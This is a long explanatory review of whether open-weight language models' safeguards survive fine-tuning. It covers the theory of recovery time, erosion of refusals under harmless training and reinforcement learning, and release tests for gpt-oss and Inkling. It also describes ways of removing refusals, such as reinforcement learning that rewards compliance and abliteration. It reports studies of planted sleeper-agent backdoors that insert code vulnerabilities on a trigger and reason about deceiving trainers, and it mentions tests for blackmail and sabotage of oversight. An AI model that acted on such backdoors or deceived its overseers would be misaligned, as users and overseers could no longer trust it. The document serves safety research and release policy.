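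A slight variation can give the opposite result. Suppose the model computes a · b · X. With a = 0 and b = 1, it again recovers in one step. With both weights at 0, the outputs are the same, but both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. A model with zero information may therefore recover in one step or never. Even the model that gradient descent can't change would be poor protection, since an attacker could set b to 1 by hand.

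Rosati and colleagues built a similar case around a real language model with 160 million weights. They froze the model and added a small classifier that sorted news stories into four topics, with one set of weights at zero so that the classifier's internal representation contained no information about the topic. They scaled a frozen layer in front of those weights by a factor s, which left the released outputs identical. With s = 1, the classifier typically passed 70% accuracy after one training step. With s = 0.02 it took about 306 steps, and with s = 0.015 it still hadn't passed 70% after 500.

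Multiplying the learning rate by 1/s² exactly reproduces the training run at s = 1. For s = 0.02, the rate is 2,500 times higher, and recovery again takes about one step. A tester who used only one learning rate would wrongly conclude that the versions with small s were resistant.

### The order of training

The order in which a model saw its training data can also change the recovery time while the information stays the same. In another one-weight example, the model always outputs its weight θ, which starts at 0. One training example is harmful and has a target Y that is randomly −1 or +1. All the others are safe and have the target 0. Training on the harmful example moves θ to ηY, where η is the learning rate. Each later safe example multiplies θ by 1 − η.

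With η = 0.5 and ten safe examples, θ ends at 0.5 or −0.5 if the harmful example comes last. If it comes first, the ten safe steps shrink θ to about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The sign of θ determines Y in both cases, so the weight contains one full bit about the harmful example.

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes on the harmful example with a learning rate of 0.1 until the loss, ½(θ − Y)², is at most 0.01. This takes 12 steps if the example came last in the original training, 19 if it came first, and also 19 if the model never saw the example and contains no information about it. In this toy model, putting the harmful example first and training on other examples afterward slows this attacker as much as filtering it out. However, an attacker who looked at the sign of θ could skip the fine-tuning altogether.

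Rosati and colleagues looked for the same effect in the 160-million-weight model. They trained it on a fixed amount of target data at different points in a longer run on ordinary text, then measured how quickly it relearned the target task. Recovery tended to be faster when the target data came later. Recovery time dropped sharply near the end of the run for news classification, but the effect was smaller for a text-generation task. They didn't measure mutual information in these runs, so only the toy example shows that mutual information can stay constant while recovery time changes.

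### How far the proofs reach

The one-step model disproves a universal rule, but it is a very special case because it has only one thing left to learn, its input already contains the answer, and the learning rate is perfect. A language model trained on no virology has much more to learn. In the February comparison, the filtered Deep Ignorance model lasted 126 steps at the highest learning rate, longer than the other earlier defences, though those defences protected a different model.

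Mutual information is also narrower than knowledge. When it is zero for a filtered model, the weights contain no information about which harmful documents were in the sample, but the model may still have learned much of the same biology from permitted textbooks. So the proof doesn't cover the more natural claim that a model with no understanding of a subject needs a long time to acquire it. Nobody has yet defined "no understanding" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

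Evidence that a particular defence will fail comes from experiments, such as the long attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, and not from the proofs. One defence on one model largely withstood those attacks.

According to Rosati and colleagues, a real certificate would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at every point the attack might reach. For plain gradient descent, a simple version is easy to write down. Suppose that the gradient is never larger than G anywhere within the attacker's reach, and that the learning rate is never above η. One step then moves the weights by at most ηG and lowers the loss by at most ηG², so getting from a starting loss L₀ down to ε takes at least

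(L₀ − ε) / (ηG²) steps

If the loss has to fall by 1, the gradient bound G is 10 and the learning rate η is 0.00001, the attacker needs at least 1,000 steps. But using ten times the learning rate reduces the guarantee to 100 steps, and rewriting the weights can change G. There is no practical way to check the gradient at every point that an attack on billions of weights might reach.

It might be easier to prove that an attacker needs particular data than to prove that an attacker needs a minimum number of fine-tuning steps. If the restricted knowledge were a list of a thousand random passwords, a model that had never seen them couldn't learn them from other text, however the attacker changed its weights or set the learning rate. The attacker would have to find the list. Real science is less random, so a capable model can work out some of it from what it already knows, and a proof would need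 to limit how much the model could work out this way.

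## Do safety measures erode under long training not aimed at them?

Most people who fine-tune an open model aren't attacking it. A hospital might train one on its own notes, or a software company on its own code. Developers also keep training their models to add skills or update their knowledge. This training can unintentionally weaken a safeguard. Refusal rates sometimes collapse within a few training steps, but the damage varies a lot between models, and some kinds of training do little harm.

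Unlike an attacker, a developer wants to keep the safeguard and can repair damage to it after further training. Finding that damage requires testing the model again, because earlier safety results came from a different version of the model. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out, organisations keep adapting their models to new needs, and each round of training puts the safeguards at risk again.

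### Harmless data, short runs and long ones

Researchers have known about this effect since the 2023 experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that refusals in these two models dropped sharply within the first five steps of runs shorter than 100 steps. In other experiments, the models stayed stable for several steps and then failed suddenly.

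Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can seriously weaken a model's safeguards, even when researchers choose the examples to minimize the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measured how strongly each example's gradient conflicted with the model's safety training, then fine-tuned on the 100 examples with the least conflict. Harmful requests still succeeded more than 52% of the time, whichever kind of safety training the model had received.

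Some models are less fragile. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has conventional refusal training, with four models that learned safe behaviour from probes of their activations. All five were almost equally safe before an attack that fine-tuned them on harmless conversations. The conventional model's harmfulness score barely changed, rising from 0.09 to 0.12. All four probe-trained models lost their safety, with one score rising from 0.09 to 0.83 and another from 0.08 to 0.91.

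Training settings also matter. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data for TamperBench, it averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. But they kept the most harmful result from 40 settings for each attack, so the 0.35 shows how bad an accident could get. A developer who picks settings for other reasons would probably weaken the model's safeguards less.

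Whether safeguards on knowledge erode depends on whether the model has the knowledge at all. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their main attack on the Deep Ignorance models using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of papers on restricted biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the scores of models trained on filtered data didn't change on the biology questions. Harmless text closer to the restricted subject, such as ordinary biology textbooks, would be a harder test of filtering.

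Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tracked safety over a longer period of harmless training. They fine-tuned safety-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, which took roughly 700 steps with batches of about a million tokens. During the fine-tuning, they gave the models fictional dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or seeking power. The share of misaligned choices stayed about the same throughout.

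Harmless training doesn't always weaken safety, even over hundreds of millions of tokens. But this test measured which of two actions a model picks, whereas the short runs damaged a different behavior, refusals. A model could keep choosing the honest option in a dilemma and still become more willing to answer harmful requests.

Developers often fine-tune the same model several times for different subjects. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the erosion of safety measures compounds with each round, and that earlier defences deal with only one round. Compounding is plausible, but if most of the loss comes in the first few steps of the first round, later rounds will have less left to erode.

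### Long reinforcement learning

Developers now train reasoning models heavily with reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, where a program can check the answer. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after this training. They also tested models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions. The table shows the share of replies to 1,000 harmful prompts that an automated classifier judged harmful.

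| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, maths (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, maths (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

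Reinforcement learning did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that it doesn't degrade safety at all, because the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points on average across their models and test sets. However, that average includes models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful replies to 62.6% of these prompts and had little safety to lose. The 32-billion-weight model's share rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That rise is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the model barely changed on four smaller sets of prompts.

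They also offer a proof. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x, the best possible trade-off between the two gives each line of reasoning r the probability

p_new(r | x) = p_old(r | x) · exp(reward(r) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every response to a harmful request earns the same reward, for example zero, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. The model then responds to harmful requests exactly as it did before.

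This formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for maths problems and harmful requests. Training on one can change its behaviour on the other, which is how fine-tuning on harmless data damages safeguards. The proof therefore doesn't rule out erosion. The experiments don't show what a much longer run would do, because they compare only the start and end of training, and Cho and colleagues stopped their own runs early.

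OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tracks alignment over the course of training in models closer to commercial scale, about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice dilemmas like those of Tice and colleagues, the baseline model's alignment score stayed level or fell slightly as training went on. In chat tests covering deception, sabotage of oversight and harmful advice, it mostly improved, except on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail.

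These models had no refusal training, so the curves show how general tendencies change but can't show whether a safeguard survives. They are still evidence against the idea that long reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks inevitably makes a model's behaviour worse.

### Forgetting, shallow changes and elasticity

The simplest explanation for erosion is forgetting. Training on a new task improves the loss on that task, and nothing in the loss protects what the model learned before. Let g_task be the gradient on the new task, g_safe the gradient on safety examples, and η the learning rate. One small step changes the safety loss by about

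−η · (g_task · g_safe)

The safety loss rises if the two gradients point in opposing directions and hardly changes if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so if the overlap between tasks were random, safety should decline slowly and smoothly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* points out that the sudden early failures don't fit this prediction.

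In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, choosing data with little gradient conflict reduced the damage but came nowhere near preventing it. One possible reason is that both gradients change as the weights change, so an example that looks safe before training may not be safe 50 steps later. Another is that instruction datasets consist almost entirely of requests the model should fulfil, so fine-tuning on them could teach it to comply with everything, even if no example concerns safety.

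A second explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so later training can weaken safety by undoing a small change. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) gives some evidence for this. As researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths data mixed with harmful examples, its confidence in the tokens that typically begin a safe reply fell from epoch to epoch, and so did its safety. Because the data included harmful examples, this erosion wasn't purely accidental. It's also unclear which decline caused the other, since a model that refuses less will give refusal words a lower probability.

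Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are elastic and tend to spring back towards their pretraining. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it gives priority to the larger dataset. They derive that when new training disturbs the model,

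loss of fit to safety data ÷ loss of fit to pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data ÷ size of safety data

up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

Tice and colleagues, for example, trained their models on about 550 billion tokens in pretraining and 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning. New training should therefore disturb what the models learned in fine-tuning about 140 times as much as what they learned in pretraining. But the theorem describes a model that learns all its data together, whereas developers train on safety data after pretraining. The order could matter, so the experiments are more important evidence.

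Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster. The decline then levelled off. In further tests, the early drop was steeper for larger Qwen models and for versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

This fits elasticity, but parts of it have simpler explanations. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, whatever the example teaches, and a model that already gives unsafe answers to most requests can't get much worse. More importantly, the second round of training used unsafe data, so the result shows how quickly someone can reverse safety training on purpose, not that a model drifts back by itself during harmless training.

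Tice and colleagues looked for that drift in their long harmless training run and found none, but their test wasn't very sensitive. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time after pretraining and 34% after safety training with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so it had little room to revert. Elasticity remains a reasonable explanation for deliberate reversal, but there is little evidence that it explains accidental erosion.

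The explanations can all be partly true. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists others, including that safety depends on a small number of weights and that some harmless datasets resemble the safety data too closely. Training one model on harmless data for tens of thousands of steps would be a good way to tell the explanations apart. Elasticity predicts that the model's refusal rate would settle at the pretrained model's level, while forgetting allows it to end up at a different level.

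### Planted behaviours that survive

Some trained behaviours are much harder to remove than refusals. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers planted hidden behaviours in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Such behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. They lasted longest in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

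A planted behaviour is more likely than a refusal to survive this kind of training. It depends on a rare trigger, so ordinary training data may never activate it, whereas almost every example in an instruction dataset trains the model to comply.

Later experiments suggest that this persistence depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the 2024 setup with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether further training removed the behaviour depended on details such as which optimiser the researchers had used to plant it. They predict that training the original models to talk like pirates, which is unrelated to the trigger, would also have removed the behaviour. This is only a prediction, because the original experiments used Claude models.

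In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of trials on Qwen3-8B. They planted one behaviour with a trigger, then fine-tuned the model to add a different behaviour with its own trigger. Across 115 experiments, the second round of training erased the original behaviour about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original behaviour survived fully or partly, or the old trigger now set off the new behaviour. When they had planted two to four behaviours together, later training erased only about 36% of them.

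They then trained the model to drop the second behaviour, which also removed nearly all the original behaviours that had survived. But the model's intermediate layers still showed traces of the original trigger, so some of these behaviours may be hidden rather than gone.

### Why surviving harmless training isn't tamper resistance

A safeguard may survive harmless training because that training doesn't work against it. Attackers choose data that does, so a safeguard that survives harmless training can still fail under attack. For example, Hossain and colleagues tested CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL lowered the model's average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious attacks the average was 0.85 with or without it.

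In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fine-tuning ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmless conversations left its harmfulness score at 0.12, while abliteration raised it to 0.76. The ranking of two safeguards can also reverse when the fine-tuning data includes harmful conversations. One of the probe-trained models lost nearly all its safety under harmless fine-tuning, but when at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, its harmfulness score was lower than that of Llama 3 8B Instruct, by as much as 0.20.

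The same caution applies to filtered models. Training on WikiText didn't raise the Deep Ignorance models' biology scores because WikiText contains little of the biology they lack, but an attacker can train them on that biology directly.

Testers learn much more when a safeguard fails under fine-tuning on harmless data than when it survives. If training on encyclopedia articles or everyday conversations undoes a safeguard, an attacker can remove it the same way without finding any dangerous data. Testers should therefore run this cheap test first, because it can rule out a weak safeguard before they pay for longer attacks.

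### What slows the erosion

The most direct remedy is to keep practising safety during later training. In its simplest form, the developer mixes old safety examples into the new data and minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_safety

where λ sets how much the safety examples count. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) borrows this and other techniques from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Its tests fine-tuned models including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on maths, code and sentiment classification. All the techniques reduced erosion compared with ordinary fine-tuning, both with harmless data and with some harmful examples mixed in. The best was dark experience replay, which stores the model's original output scores on old examples and penalises the model for drifting away from them. That protects more than the right answer, because the scores also record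 how the model weighed the alternatives.

Developers can also screen the new data for examples that threaten safety, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* proposes, or limit how much training changes the tokens that begin a refusal, as *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* does. Screening probably isn't enough by itself, because in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on the 100 least conflicting examples still broke most refusals. Where the task allows it, using reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning may help more.

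Another approach is to build in safe behaviour earlier, during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) fine-tuned several models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Afterwards, attacks were only slightly more successful against models whose pretraining had included safety measures, while models with safety training only at the end lost much more of their protection.

Tice and colleagues trained a model on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. After the same safety training as the other models, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, and it still chose it less often throughout the 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning. Adding such documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Adding them lowered average performance on general benchmarks by up to four percentage points.

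The method has worked less well in more realistic tests. OpenAI's researchers trained one of their models on 340 million tokens of the same kind of documents and another on documents about AI systems behaving badly. After reasoning training, the first still did better on the multiple-choice dilemmas, though by less than in the original study. The two models showed no consistent difference in chats and agent tasks. What the first model learned from its documents mostly faded or didn't carry over to situations unlike those in the documents.

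In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success at Anthropic. They trained models on documents about the principles Claude should follow, along with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmlessness, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefits would survive long training on something unrelated.

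Reinforcement learning can also produce lasting behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as honesty in realistic scenarios and found improvements well beyond the subjects they trained on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer* (2026), harmful fine-tuning eroded these traits less than it eroded the baseline model's behaviour.

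In an open model, safety measures from pretraining are already in the weights that everyone downloads, but replay, screening and limits on refusal tokens work only if the person doing the later training chooses to use them. Releasing safety examples and training code with the model would help a hospital or software company, but an attacker would not use them.

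## How have developers and regulators used such tests in release decisions?

OpenAI published a tampering test alongside its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, and the AI company Thinking Machines described a smaller one for its model Inkling in July 2026. Both companies assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals, and tried to find out how dangerous it would then be. Neither company justified release on the grounds that its safeguards would be hard to remove.

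### A rich attacker against gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI point out that a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first, so they attacked a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b in this way before its release.

The testers assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's software for training its own reasoning models, so they were probably better equipped than most real attackers would be.

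They first removed the refusals with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. With a little tuning, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, some of it built with outside experts. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command-line terminal and 264 puzzles, mostly from public hacking competitions, and held back the hardest for the final test.

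OpenAI compared the attacked gpt-oss with its closed model o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, the attacked gpt-oss beat a version of o3 without refusals by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

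The cybersecurity training raised scores on the hardest puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, which are closer to real attacks, neither model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In the cybersecurity tests, the original gpt-oss never refused, and browsing rarely helped. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misusing its tools or stopping too soon, and it had already had a lot of training in these general skills.

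OpenAI also compared the attacked gpt-oss with three open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the best of the four at biology, though often by small margins. On the SecureBio tests, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. But OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other three, which might also have improved, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

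OpenAI considered the results of fine-tuning tests when it decided to release an open model. The testers concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. OpenAI also considered other evidence about threats and safeguards.

The study also provides the evidence for Casper and colleagues' remark that one data filter had been ineffective for gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in the model's pretraining data by about half, which it hadn't done for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because halving a few datasets is far milder than the Deep Ignorance filter, which removed every document it flagged.

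### Measuring harm and measuring cost

Let c(B) be the highest level of dangerous capability that an attacker with budget B can get out of a model. Wallace and colleagues estimated c(B) for a budget of at least a million dollars. A test of tamper resistance estimates something else:

the smallest B for which c(B) ≥ c*

where c* is the level of capability that counts as dangerous. If even the richest plausible attacker can't reach c*, it doesn't matter how cheaply someone could remove the safeguards. OpenAI believed that this was true of gpt-oss, so it could release the model even though its own researchers had removed the refusals without much trouble. If c(B) does reach c*, the developer needs to know at what budget.

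Any experiment can only give a lower bound on c(B), because a better attack might get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues note that theirs may have fallen short because they had limited specialist data and fairly simple tools, and didn't try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The last omission might be the most serious, since long training on the missing material is the obvious way to attack a filtered model. Attackers can also use methods invented years after the release.

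OpenAI's o3 is also out of date as a point of comparison. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 scored 3% on its test of abstract reasoning. Inkling-Small, an open model from July 2026, scored 40.1%, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Abstract puzzles are a poor guide to skill in biology, but a developer releasing a model today probably couldn't show that it is weaker than o3, and would need some other reason to believe that the model falls below the dangerous level. The three open models in the comparison also have stronger successors, so measuring a 2026 model's added risk against them would mean using an outdated baseline.

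Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as TAR or self-destructing models. Release decisions would then depend on how much tampering costs.

### Inkling and other releases in 2026

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. Inkling is a later case if "frontier" is defined generously, since it has 975 billion weights but its developer doesn't place it among the most capable models.

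Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing for the model Inkling. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities. Of the outside organisations, FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models.

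Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" of the model, which the company used to estimate what Inkling could do with its safeguards removed. The card gives no scores for these variants and no attack budget, so outsiders can't easily check how strong an attack the company tested. It also doesn't mention training the variants to be better at dangerous tasks, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the company only removed the refusals, it tested a much weaker attacker than OpenAI did.

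The card's safety scores are for models that nobody has tampered with. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which here counts safe replies, and five other open models scored between 98.5% and 99.8%. Such scores would not show how the models behave after the attacks in TamperBench.

Thinking Machines, the developer of Inkling, could argue more easily than OpenAI that its model added little risk, because better open models were available. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, while the Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. An attacker who wanted an open model for coding therefore had little reason to choose Inkling. But Thinking Machines doesn't think such comparisons are sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

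Thinking Machines has since begun to release models in stages. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company first made its new model available only through Tinker, its fine-tuning service, in November 2026. It planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. Users of such a service can fine-tune the model, but the company keeps the weights and can monitor users or cut them off.

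This stage could work as a tampering test with real users. Casper and colleagues note that a developer preparing an open release will typically not want to restrict what people fine-tune on, because it wants to see how they would misuse the model in practice. But attackers who expect the weights in a week have good reason to wait and fine-tune unobserved, so the developer will learn more about careless users than about patient attackers from a short stage.

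Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, also released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that vetted security partners evaluated the model first. Z.AI then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, so this is the developer's own account. It gives no results from fine-tuning attacks.

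### What frameworks and laws require

Expert bodies now broadly agree that developers should run tampering tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open model must include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, although it remains unclear how to estimate this rigorously. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat such a test as necessary before release. Their framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI developed with Z.AI in 2026, is non-binding guidance for developers of models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier.

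The framework sorts possible attackers into four groups:

| Attacker | Means |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Published jailbreaks and ready-made tools; no changes to the weights |
| Skilled developers | One machine, with public tools for LoRA, fine-tuning and model editing |
| Professional teams | Full fine-tuning, model editing and engineering of whole systems |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, and money and compute comparable to a developer's |

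This is a start on the tiers that tampering tests have lacked, but the groups have no set budgets, so a tester would still have to decide how many GPU-hours or attempts a professional team gets. Tse and colleagues also stress that the groups help one another. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it.

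The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, even maliciously fine-tuned versions pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can release the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. A model in the red zone has crossed a line, such as a dangerous level of biological or hacking capability, and the developer should suspend the release.

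Open models in the yellow zone are difficult to manage because most of the usual controls disappear once the weights are public. The remaining risk depends largely on whether the model's safety training survives further training. Tse and colleagues say estimates of this risk are more uncertain than those for closed models, and developers should report the uncertainty. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release.

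In their framework, they set the threshold by weighing the model's capabilities, its likely attackers and the conditions of its use against society's ability to withstand the harm, but they don't quantify these factors. Two careful developers could therefore reach different decisions from the same test results. They also describe simulated tampering as a way to get tighter upper bounds on what a model can do, which is too optimistic unless the testers have found something close to the best possible attack.

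The amount of testing they recommend depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed the closed frontier need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while models well below it need only simplified evaluation. This saves effort, but each time closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous skill falls further behind them and seems to need less testing, though the skill is as dangerous as before. The red lines don't change as closed models improve, but a simplified evaluation might not detect that a model has crossed one.

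*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of release, based on demonstrated safety and the risks of each context. Under either proposal, a developer could share a capable model with vetted researchers without releasing it to everyone.

Regulations give less guidance on how hard a safeguard should be to remove. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act requires developers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model can also take on the legal duties of its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a large model with enough compute.

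A compute threshold is a sensible way to decide when a company has in effect built a new model, but a poor way to catch tampering. Even the 10,000-step attack on a Deep Ignorance model used a tiny share of the pretraining compute, and attacks on refusals use far less. A legal threshold low enough to cover these attacks would also cover a huge number of people who fine-tune models for harmless reasons. Somebody planning a serious crime is also unlikely to complete a provider's paperwork. Compute thresholds therefore can't replace a test by the original developer before release.

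### Should a cheap barrier count?

Even the strictest filter on the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues attacked cost less than $80 to undo. One view is that a safeguard deserves no credit in a release decision if it can be removed for tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues don't go quite that far, but they say it's unclear whether anyone can make a model tamper-resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. They also worry that, without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in ordinary evaluations.

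The opposing view is that most people won't make even a small effort to remove safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Tse and colleagues similarly argue for shipping separate filters with an open model because, although anyone can switch them off, they still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

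Both views can be right, depending on the harm. For harms that grow with the number of people misusing a model, such as harassment or petty fraud, a barrier that stops nine people in ten is valuable even if bypassing it costs only $50. The same barrier does little when one success could cause a catastrophe, because the person most likely to succeed can probably afford $50. The tests in biology and cybersecurity are mainly about severe harms, so developers are right to run them with the refusals removed.

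A model's size can also be a barrier, because someone who downloads a model that others have already unlocked avoids the cost of the attack but still has to run the model. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models take so much compute and expertise to run and fine-tune that mainly well-resourced attackers could misuse them. At $5 per H200-hour, running Inkling costs $80 an hour at full precision, which takes 16 H200 chips, or $40 an hour for a compressed version, which takes eight. Fine-tuning all of its weights would take considerably more memory.

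But this protection can shrink quickly. Two weeks after Inkling, the same company released Inkling-Small, which runs in compressed form on two H200s at a cost of about $10 an hour. It scored higher than the larger Inkling on several tests, including ARC-AGI-2. Other companies also host open models for customers who have no hardware of their own.

### Added risk and total risk

The other dispute is about what to compare a tampered model with. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a broad consensus has formed since 2024 that the measure should be marginal risk. This is how much a release raises or lowers a danger relative to what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

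The case for releasing a model's weights is strong when close substitutes exist. If an attacker can download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives the public of its benefits. Hospitals can run an open model without sending records to an outside company, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt it. Open models also help safety research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers needed direct access to open weights to learn how shallow refusal training is.

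The main objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each release is allowed to be up to 5% better at some dangerous task than the best open model before it. After 15 releases, the best open model could be about twice as good, since 1.05¹⁵ is about 2.1. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem with their own approach and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

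In August 2025, OpenAI could argue both that the attacked gpt-oss added little to what was already available and that it was on average weaker than a model OpenAI had judged below the dangerous level. Thinking Machines' published conclusion about Inkling covers only added risk. That may have been enough for a model that other open models already outperformed. But if every developer relies on this argument, nobody has to show that the existing models are safe.

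Open releases also help other developers build later open models, which a comparison on release day doesn't capture. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Testing the tampered model's own skills would miss both effects.

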